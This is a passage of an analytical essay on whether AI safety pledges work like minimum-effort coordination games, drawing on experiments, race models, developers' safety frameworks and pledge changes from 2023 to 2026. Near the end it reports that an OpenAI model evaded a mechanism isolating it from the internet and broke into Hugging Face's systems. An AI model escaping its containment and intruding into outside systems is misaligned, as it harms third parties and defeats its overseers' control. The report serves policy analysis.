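The advantage of teams also depends on whether groups stay the same. Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and So (2015), in *Team versus individual behavior in the minimum effort coordination game*, compared groups of five individuals with groups of five two-person teams. In fixed groups, teams did at least as well as individuals. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups at random, coordination failure was pervasive among teams. In fixed groups, a public recommendation to choose the highest effort, or a bonus meant to encourage it, worked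 about equally well for individuals and teams, but reshuffled teams still found coordination much harder.

### Experienced managers

Experiments on rescuing a failing group allow a direct comparison between students and professionals. They use Brandts and Cooper's company game, in which employees play ten rounds with a low bonus before a manager takes over. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) reports that in one set of these experiments, 77 of 86 groups had a minimum effort of zero by the end of those rounds. Each hour of minimum effort brought the manager 60 points, minus the bonus for each of the four employees, so a bonus of 15 points would have used up the whole gain.

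Cooper (2006), in *Are experienced managers experts at overcoming coordination failure?*, compared undergraduates in the manager's role with students on an executive MBA course in Cleveland. The MBA students had at least ten years of work experience, including five as supervisors, and earned more than $120,000 a year on average. They rescued failing groups significantly faster than the undergraduates.

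The executives achieved this by more often writing the kind of message that also worked best for undergraduates, not by offering more money or finding a new way to persuade people. This suggests that results from student managers apply to professionals, though professionals may turn a group round faster than student results indicate. Cooper compared people who already had successful careers with people who had not yet started one, so the executives' advantage may come from ability or confidence instead of experience. The study also provides little evidence on whether experienced employees would avoid the initial failure.

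### Craftsmen paid by the worst result

Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp (2022), in *Knowledge acquisition or incentive to foster coordination?*, ran a weakest-link game with 36 craftsmen who renovate houses in north-eastern France. Their trade has a similar structure, since one badly fitted window can spoil the insulation everyone else installed.

The craftsmen did the dull task of counting the ones in tables of ones and zeros. Their pay depended on their own results for five rounds, then on the worst result in a fixed group of three for the next five. In the group rounds, each person's result was measured against a target that reflected their speed. Nine of the 36 craftsmen had taken a course on coordinating their work with other trades.

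The trained craftsmen did better than the untrained ones when each was paid individually. Under weakest-link group pay, the untrained craftsmen caught up, while the trained ones did not improve significantly. Group pay therefore seems to have raised the untrained craftsmen's worst results, with no sign that effort fell to a low level.

In a final stage, the three members of each group took turns within a shared six-minute limit. Trained craftsmen who went early did less than they had under individual pay, apparently to leave enough time for the last person. Their lower effort may have been a way of protecting the group's result.

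This is weak evidence about the minimum-effort game. The trained craftsmen formed only three groups, as Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp stress. Everyone worked under individual pay first, so practice could explain some of the later improvement. Working harder also took concentration but cost the craftsmen no money, so the task resembled the 1990 rounds in which effort was free and nearly everyone chose 7.

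### People who already feel close

Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) asked whether existing relationships affect coordination. They measured "group cohesion" by adapting a psychological scale of how much people feel at one with each other. In a series of experiments, including a preregistered replication, more cohesive groups were more likely to reach the better equilibria of a weakest-link game. The effect was large compared with other influences.

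Gächter and colleagues found that cohesive groups chose high effort mainly because their members expected more effort from each other. A group may therefore not need affection to coordinate if its members have some other good reason to trust one another. Friends might also choose high effort because they care about each other's earnings. If four players with the 1990 payoffs valued the others' earnings as much as their own, each would prefer 7 to 1 once the chance that the other three would all choose 7 passed 12.5%, instead of 50%.

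Group identity can also reduce effort. According to Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp, a 2014 experiment by Chen and colleagues found that reminding students of their shared school improved coordination, while reminding them of their ethnic identity made high effort less likely.

### Continental's punctuality bonus

In February 1995 Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus if the whole company met a goal for on-time flights. Such schemes at US airlines paid each employee between $65 and $100 for a successful month.

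Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found that a firm-wide bonus raised performance, and delays fell. Economists would usually expect such a scheme to fail because each worker has so little influence on the result. If one person's slacking made a $65 bonus less likely by one chance in a thousand, it would cost that person 6.5 cents on average.

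They compared the change in performance at airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with the change at airports where workers were not. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as better weather across the country, should cancel out.

Knez and Simester attribute the result to how the work was organised. Employees worked in autonomous groups whose members could watch each other, so a slow worker faced disapproval from colleagues who stood to lose money. The tasks also depended on each other. A late departure makes the gate, its staff and its equipment unavailable for the next flight, and may delay connecting passengers elsewhere. As Brandts summarises the argument, a company-wide bonus assured each group that the others had a reason to work harder too.

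Continental did not, however, show that 35,000 people can succeed in a minimum-effort game, because the company's score depended on the share of all flights that arrived on time, and one bad crew could hardly change that. Preparing a single flight resembles such a game among a few small groups, since the flight waits for the slowest of its crews. If the bonus had required every flight to be on time, and each of 1,000 flights a month was 99% likely to be punctual, the company would have paid it in about one month in 23,000.

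The study also cannot fully separate the effect of the bonus from the rest of the company's recovery. AirlineGeeks' *The Continental Turnaround* recounts that, around the same time, managers burned the rule book in front of employees, made profit-sharing a priority and put up bulletin boards with company news. Since the bonus covered all of Continental's hourly employees, the ineligible workers presumably worked for other firms and would have missed most of these changes too, so the comparison would show the combined effect of the bonus and the other changes. On the other hand, a plane that leaves one airport on time also helps the next airport, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

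Better punctuality figures do not always mean more effort. The US government counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, a study of the government's rankings, notes that airlines cannot predict which flights will land close to that limit, so any gaming has to happen on the day of the flight and involve front-line staff. Employees with a bonus at stake could hurry a flight that is 16 minutes late and neglect one that is an hour late.

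### Language models as players

Several studies from 2026 have AI language models play coordination games. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), five agents choose efforts from 0 to 5 in a minimum-effort game with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. To prefer 5 to 0, an agent needs to be about 90% sure that each of the others will choose 5. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses ten agents, efforts from 0 to 10 and a ratio of 2, which raises the required confidence in each of the others to 93%. In some versions the agents can discuss strategy first. The study relates models' behaviour in this and five other games to how well teams of those models do scientific work.

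The study's instructions warn the agents that if anyone chooses low effort, "high-effort players lose out", which might itself make them cautious. The study also lists zero as the game's Nash equilibrium, although the players are in equilibrium whenever they all choose the same effort, from 0 to 10. Agents who all chose 10 would therefore seem to have departed from equilibrium when they had found the best one.

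*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) used related games to test whether copies of the same model could coordinate without messages when they knew they were playing with copies of themselves. Pairs scored above the Nash benchmark in most types of game, especially where they had to choose the same action. Larger teams were far less reliable, and most models scored below the benchmark when each player had three actions. Copies that always reasoned alike would match as easily in a large group as in a pair, so either the copies' choices varied or the larger games required them to choose different actions from one another.

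*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that LLMs overreact to results, keep switching between choices and adapt little from one game to the next. In Crawford's model, a group's effort stops falling only when such random changes die away. LLMs that behave this way would therefore probably do worse than people in a minimum-effort game, although this study used a different game.

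*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several providers and generations on games that included two stag hunts. In one game, a player should take the risk if the other player is at least 67% likely to take it, and in the second game the threshold is 75%. The models diverged on cooperation, so a result for one may not hold for its successor, let alone for a human.

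These experiments with language models are useful to people who want AI agents to work in teams, but they provide very little evidence about human firms. A language model has no wages to lose and no colleagues to face the next day, and its training data probably included descriptions of the 1990 results.

### Which laboratory findings have outside support

The Continental case is the best evidence from outside the laboratory that a shared reward can raise effort when people's tasks depend on each other. Brandts cites similar evidence from Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi's 1997 study of steel plants, where a breakdown at one point can stop the whole line. The Continental case is also consistent with laboratory evidence that letting people see what their colleagues are doing helps, but Knez and Simester inferred the role of monitoring from how the work was organised.

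The evidence on messages from managers extends to experienced professionals, but only in a laboratory game. The evidence that existing social ties and joint decisions help also comes from games with experimental payoffs.

The airline and the steel plants provide no evidence for the most consistent laboratory result, that effort collapses in large groups whose members cannot communicate. They also don't test whether non-binding promises between equals work, whether a good precedent lasts, or whether a group can grow from a pair without losing coordination. Accidents don't test these things either. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because one component failed in the cold, which shows that a weak link can destroy everything that depends on it, but not that anyone reduced their effort because they doubted their colleagues.

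Suitable organisations may be hard to find because few could survive if their results depended on the least careful of thousands of people. Organisations use inspectors, spare parts and supervisors to catch mistakes, which the laboratory game leaves out.

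## Whether AI safety pledges form a minimum-effort game

If safety pledges form a minimum-effort game, developers who trust each other have no reason to break them, and the experiments on messages, leaders and group size are a fair guide to what will happen. Trust won't help if developers would rather be careless whatever their rivals do, and most of those experiments then concern a different problem. Whether pledges form such a game depends on conditions that an experimenter can simply impose: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward, nobody gains by doing less than careful partners, effort costs everyone the same, and players can see effort and change it.

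### Whether the least careful developer sets the risk

This condition fits deliberate misuse best. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, and stronger safeguards on the others will not stop them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI mitigated every risk from its own systems, other companies might still deploy dangerous ones.

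The condition fits poorly when a product mainly harms the developer's own customers. A company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice may lose those customers, while a more careful rival keeps its own. The rival benefits from its own care whatever other developers do, as it would from building Brooks's dike around its own land.

Models of catastrophic accidents differ on whose care affects the risk. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's level of safety matters, so a careless team that loses does no harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk depends on how far the more advanced of two firms has moved ahead of safety research. If the firms start level, the one that holds back least ends up more advanced, so restraint follows a weakest-link rule. But a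 firm that is far behind can race for some time without adding to the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds up the risks from all the labs. In an illustrative scenario, three labs racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe together. If one raced and the other two created no risk, the chance would be about 37%, whereas under a minimum rule it would still be 75%. Adding risks gives almost the same answer as a minimum rule only when one lab is much more dangerous than the rest. If four labs each run a 1% risk and a fifth runs a 20% risk, the total is about 23%, and it falls only to 20% if the four eliminate theirs.

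Businesses that adapt general models for hospitals, law firms or banks can add their own safeguards, which can sometimes make up for a careless developer. But this may encourage the developer to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a legal minimum of safety that applies only to the adapting companies. If the minimum is low, the developer leaves more of the safety work to them, and the final product can be less safe than it would be without the law.

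The minimum-effort game also requires each player to gain more from a higher minimum than the extra effort costs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer who slows down for safety loses ground to competitors while society gets the benefit. The developer shares in that benefit if a disaster would ruin its business, but it can't lose more than it owns. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst harms. A developer's own share of the benefit may then be worth less than what it loses by slowing down.

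### The case that developers are in a race

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why a developer might not match careful rivals' safety. Each team has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

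Suppose that nobody knows anyone's skill and all n teams have chosen the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Assurance would not help these teams. Even if each were certain that all the others would choose full safety, it would still cut its own. Minding less about losing would help: if e fell to 0.5, two teams would choose full safety.

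In more recent models, competition also makes developers less careful. In Gan's scenario, racing labs complete the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the contest for a commercial prize, and the rest to each lab ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

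In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume that developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Careless developers, who skip precautions, move s times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability p. When the prize is close, everyone is better off if all are careful when p is above 1 − 1/s, but carefulness spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness spreads although it leaves everyone worse off. This range is wider in larger groups because they are more likely to include at least one careless developer, who then wins.

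Their payoffs imply that this range contains two different games. Two careful developers split the prize equally. If one turns careless, it gets the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, unless disaster strikes. When the probability of disaster, p, is below about 67%, that is worth more than half the prize, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67% and 78%, a developer does better by being careful if it knows its rival will be careful, but carelessness is the better choice if it thinks the rival is equally likely to be either.

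### The case that developers lack assurance

Some developers' statements about themselves fit the second kind of game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and show that when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. But an executive who planned to race might also say that he would pause if everyone else did.

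*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument with simpler arithmetic. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, then building alone is worse than a joint pause once the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, and the race becomes a stag hunt. If a catastrophe would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50%. A commenter objects that the leaders of AI companies may value winning very highly, because it could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

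Even if the race is a stag hunt, a small doubt that the rival will pause can keep it going. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and the ratio is nine to one, as in the post. When the chance of catastrophe is 12%, a developer should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will pause too. When the chance is 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, combine the two views. They describe an unchecked race to the bottom as having a single bad equilibrium, and ask how to change the race so that cooperation becomes rational. They list five changes that would help. Four have a counterpart in the minimum-effort game: more trust, a larger reward when all are careful, a smaller loss for someone who is careful alone, and a worse result when all are careless. The fifth is a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and in the minimum-effort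 game that gain is already zero.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two firms can be in either kind of game, depending on the risk. At low risk, they cannot sustain what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a joint agreement to advance only as fast as safety research. At moderate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In one of their moderate-risk examples, where neither firm is ahead, each gets a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. As in the minimum-effort game, both do better if they pace together, but a firm that slows down while its rival races does slightly worse than if it had raced too.

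Whether a pledge forms a minimum-effort game also depends on what it promises. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This division seems sensible because a developer that promises to publish test results probably gives up little of its lead, while one that promises to delay a model could give up a lot.

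There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), each player in 172 pairs chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high after their rival had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. This pattern looks like matching, but it came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed. Each player's unsafe choices also risked only that player's own winnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about a danger that everyone shares.

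### A competitive gain in the 1990 game

An invented example, which none of these papers contains, shows how a minimum-effort game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer gains d for each step it is less careful than its rivals, because it releases products sooner, and loses d for each step it is more careful. The payoff becomes

payoff = a × (group minimum) − b × (own effort) + d × (rivals' average effort − own effort) + c

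When all developers make the same effort, the new term is zero and earnings are the same as before. But each step of effort now costs a developer b + d instead of b. Everyone choosing 7 remains an equilibrium only if d is below a − b, which is 10 cents with the 1990 payoffs. If d is exactly 10 cents, a developer whose rivals all choose 7 earns the same at every effort level.

A developer also needs more confidence in its rivals. If they will either all choose 7 or all choose 1, it should choose 7 over 1 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is at least (b + d)/a, instead of b/a. The table shows this threshold and the chance of choosing 7 that it implies for each rival if they decide independently.

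| Competitive gain per step | Earnings from choosing 1 when all rivals choose 7 | Confidence needed that all rivals choose 7 | In each of 4 rivals | In each of 19 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | $0.70 | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 5 cents | $1.00 | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| 8 cents | $1.18 | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 12 cents | $1.42 | No confidence is enough | – | – |

In the last row, being careless is the best choice whatever the rivals do, although everyone would be better off if all were careful. In the second and third rows, careful developers would keep a pledge if they were sure the others would too, but they would need more confidence in each other than the players in the 1990 experiment.

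The competitive gain also strengthens Aumann's objection to cheap talk, because a developer that plans to be careless gains d for every step its promise persuades its rivals to add.

A penalty can offset the competitive gain. If d is 12 cents and a developer pays 5 cents for each step below its promised effort, its net gain from undercutting its rivals falls to 7 cents. High effort is an equilibrium again, though developers still need to be 85% sure that all their rivals will choose it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a related arrangement. A pledge takes effect only if both developers agree to it, and a developer that then breaks it loses some of its speed. Developers that never agreed face no penalty. Where carelessness would otherwise spread, this arrangement produces more safe behaviour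 than punishment alone, and it leaves developers free to move fast when the risk is low.

### Five developers or twenty

Whether five or twenty developers is the more realistic count depends partly on which models are dangerous. If only the most advanced model can cause a catastrophe, the few developers near the frontier matter most. Many more developers matter if a somewhat older model is enough to help someone build a weapon.

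The thresholds with no competitive gain, 84% for five developers and 96% for twenty, assume that rivals decide independently. Real developers don't, because they watch each other's releases, hire each other's staff, answer to many of the same governments and read the same news. Suppose there is an even chance that nineteen rivals will all act alike, and that otherwise they decide independently. If each is 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all of them will be is about 52%, just above the 50% needed. If they always decided independently, it would be 14%.

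A public event that reassures all developers at once could therefore achieve much more than private assurances. The same links can also make everyone lose confidence together, for instance when a new competitor appears or a government drops a rule they had all expected.

### Unequal costs, hidden effort and mistakes that last

Precautions burden some developers more than others. Askell and colleagues mention the expense of testing and research, the loss of a lead over rivals, and the lost revenue from products that a careful company decides not to build. They expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, since a small delay can then make a company lose its position. In the 1990 game, a developer that paid 18 cents a step instead of 10 would choose to be careful only if it were at least 90% sure that all the others would be, and one that paid more than 20 cents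 would never choose to be careful. A voluntary pledge may therefore require no more than its most reluctant signatory will accept.

AI safety pledges also lack a common scale of effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers' safety frameworks consist largely of "if-then commitments", which require certain precautions once a model reaches a stated level of capability. These frameworks cover different risks and use different thresholds. Amazon's, for example, covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Two companies' frameworks therefore can't be rated 4 and 7, like the effort levels players choose in the experiments.

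Effort is also hard to observe. Askell and colleagues note that even people who understand an AI system technically may struggle to measure how safe it is, and that a company could break an agreement unintentionally. Outsiders may also learn about a new model only after its developer has used it internally for months. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, such a delay lets a firm build a lead before its rival can respond. If the level of risk above the safety threshold is constant, then with the numbers from the middling-risk example, pacing lasts only if the rival finds out before the secret lead is worth about 36% in extra profit.

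However, more information about rivals can also increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that when two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% in the example with μ and e equal to 1. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it knows how close the race is but cannot respond if its rival is careless. Developers who want to support a pledge need information about each other's precautions more than about each other's skill.

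*Racing to Ruin* adds a problem of trust, because each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops racing. When trust is low, firms race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. Faster monitoring can make things worse when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

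The last difference from the laboratory is that developers cannot undo some mistakes. A student who chose 1 could choose 7 in the next round, and failed groups sometimes recovered. A developer can also tighten its precautions after a careless year, but it can't take back a model whose files it has published or reverse a catastrophe. Pausing development may not remove the danger either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up, while *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the risk ends when development stops. If the first assumption is right, a group of developers that starts badly has less chance to learn from its failures than the laboratory groups had.

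### What the experiments predict for pledges

Despite these differences, the experiments suggest some testable predictions about pledges made since 2023 that carry no penalties. Some of the predictions cover dates that have already passed, so getting those right is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

1. If fifteen or more developers sign a pledge, at least one will miss a clear commitment within two years. Within another year, at least one signatory that had kept its word will weaken its own precautions. No fixed laboratory group of twelve or more kept its minimum above the lowest level, though none of those groups could exchange promises.

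2. By December 2026, signatories will have kept a larger share of the promises that name an action and a date than of those that only promise "appropriate" care. Players who announced an exact number told the others what to expect, which a vague promise can't do. None of the experiments tested vague promises directly, so this prediction is less certain than the first.

3. By the end of 2027, precautions that outsiders can check, such as published test results, will have held up better than those they can't, such as safeguards on models that only staff use. When groups bargained over their earnings, contributions held up only if members could see who had contributed what.

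4. When one developer adopts a costly precaution first, most of its close rivals will adopt a weaker version within a year, and at least one will do much less. If that rival has not caught up within three years, the leader will cut back. In Kent, followers of a leader who chose 7 came close on average, but the lowest follower left the leader with little reward. Gan's model also predicts that rivals will slow only part of the way when one lab restrains itself.

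5. A pledge that starts with two or three developers and adds others one at a time will have a better record after two years than one that starts with fifteen. It will suffer if several join at once, as Fehr's merged groups did. If nobody has tried this by the end of 2027, the prediction will remain untested.

6. If a capable developer stays outside a pledge, at least one signatory will weaken its own commitments by the end of 2027 and give competition as the reason. Unlike the excluded players in Riedl and colleagues' experiment, a developer outside a pledge can still make things worse for everyone else. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed for this kind of response, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, since it took competition into account in a way that favoured tolerating more risk.

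Most of these predictions would also hold in a prisoner's dilemma, but the timing of a breach may help distinguish the two games. In a minimum-effort game, a developer weakens its precautions when it sees or expects a rival to do less. If it weakens them while all its close rivals are visibly keeping their pledges and seem likely to continue, its competitive gain is probably too large for assurance about rivals to help. The developer's own explanation is weak evidence, because it could blame a careless rival in either game.

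## What happened to AI safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful AI models before release and take other precautions. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. A company that broke its promise would face no penalty.

### The White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how many of the promises the 16 companies had visibly kept. There were eight:

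- testing models by trying to make them misbehave, known as red-teaming
- sharing information about risks
- protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- labelling AI-generated content
- reporting publicly on what models can and can't do
- studying risks to society
- working on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first seven companies made these promises only for models more powerful than any released at the time. The September group made them for models more powerful than each company's own best model.

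Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, scored lowest, with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%.

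A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed companies to publishing anything. A company with excellent security may have good reasons to keep quiet about it, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But rival companies had to rely on the same public documents as the researchers. A company that published nothing about protecting its model weights gave the other signatories little assurance, even if its security was good, and the White House had set up no way to check.

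Even a small group could fail to keep a clear promise. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. According to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of the four had not provided that access by late April 2024.

### The Seoul promises

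In May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China signed a more demanding pledge, which the UK and South Korean governments published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to state the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point.

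Each company chose its own threshold, though, and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. This resembles a minimum-effort game in which all players announce that they will choose a number, then choose it themselves and can lower it later.

The deadline makes this pledge easier to check than the White House one. In March 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Ten of them were among the sixteen that had signed in Seoul. The six signatories not on METR's list included Mistral AI and Zhipu.

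### Clauses about rivals

Three leading developers state in their frameworks that their precautions may depend on what other developers do. The most detailed wording is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version as of 2 December 2026.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" while it keeps a significant lead |
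| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less | "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", without necessarily delaying |

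A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

The table omits the case that worries people most, in which several developers are closely matched and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover.

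The second row is close to a player's best reply in a minimum-effort game, which is to be careful if everybody else is, and it has the same weakness. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors and is 90% sure of each one's safety measures. If its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 66% sure of all four, which may not count as strong evidence. If every developer adopted this clause and nothing else, they could all be careful or all be careless without anyone breaking a promise. The clause would help a careful group stay careful, but in a careless group somebody would need another reason to become careful first.

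Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 describes some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless everyone takes them. The company warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

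Players in the laboratory also lowered their effort to match each other, but they didn't usually announce beforehand that they would. An announcement might discourage a rival from being the first to cut its precautions, but everyone also learns from it that the most careful developers expect to have to cut theirs.

### What the developers changed, and why

Most of the documented changes come from Anthropic, which publishes a change log with its policy. That doesn't mean Anthropic changed its precautions more than others did.

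| Date | Change | Effect on precautions | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and stops promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many outside users is the likelier danger |
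| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to meet its safety standard whatever rivals do, and starts publishing risk reports and safety goals | Weaker promise, more reporting | One careful company cannot control the overall risk |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of risk reports | Stronger | None given |
| July 2026 | Anthropic shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, and must disclose when it redacts the public version | Mixed | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |
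| August 2026 | OpenAI extends its monitoring of models and secures its research environments | Stronger | A security breach, and signs that its Astra model could be dangerous |
| September 2026 | OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for Astra | Stronger | Further tests confirmed the danger |

The February 2026 change matters most for the comparison with the experiments. Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. Nine months later, it turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would follow only under conditions like those in the table of clauses.

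Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to put the highest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that a security standard strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

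That last reason doesn't fit the minimum-effort game well, because any student in Texas could choose 7 alone, even if it was unwise. If a company can't reach the highest level alone, it needs help from its rivals or from a government, as well as assurance about what its rivals will do.

Anthropic withdrew a promise about future models but kept the precautions it was already taking. It had introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost, and the July policy commits it to maintaining or improving them.

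GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment Anthropic won't follow. GovAI's researchers also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI tightened its precautions after an accident in the summer of 2026, when one of its models got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, attributed the changes to this incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools,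 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Public figures for the burden a precaution places on a developer are rare. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for something else, and OpenAI accepted the overhead without any agreement that others would do the same.

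Accounts differ on how careful OpenAI was before the accident. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In late September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

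### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Employees can't bind their companies, but because the letter is public, every developer can see at the same time that many people at its rivals want restraint.

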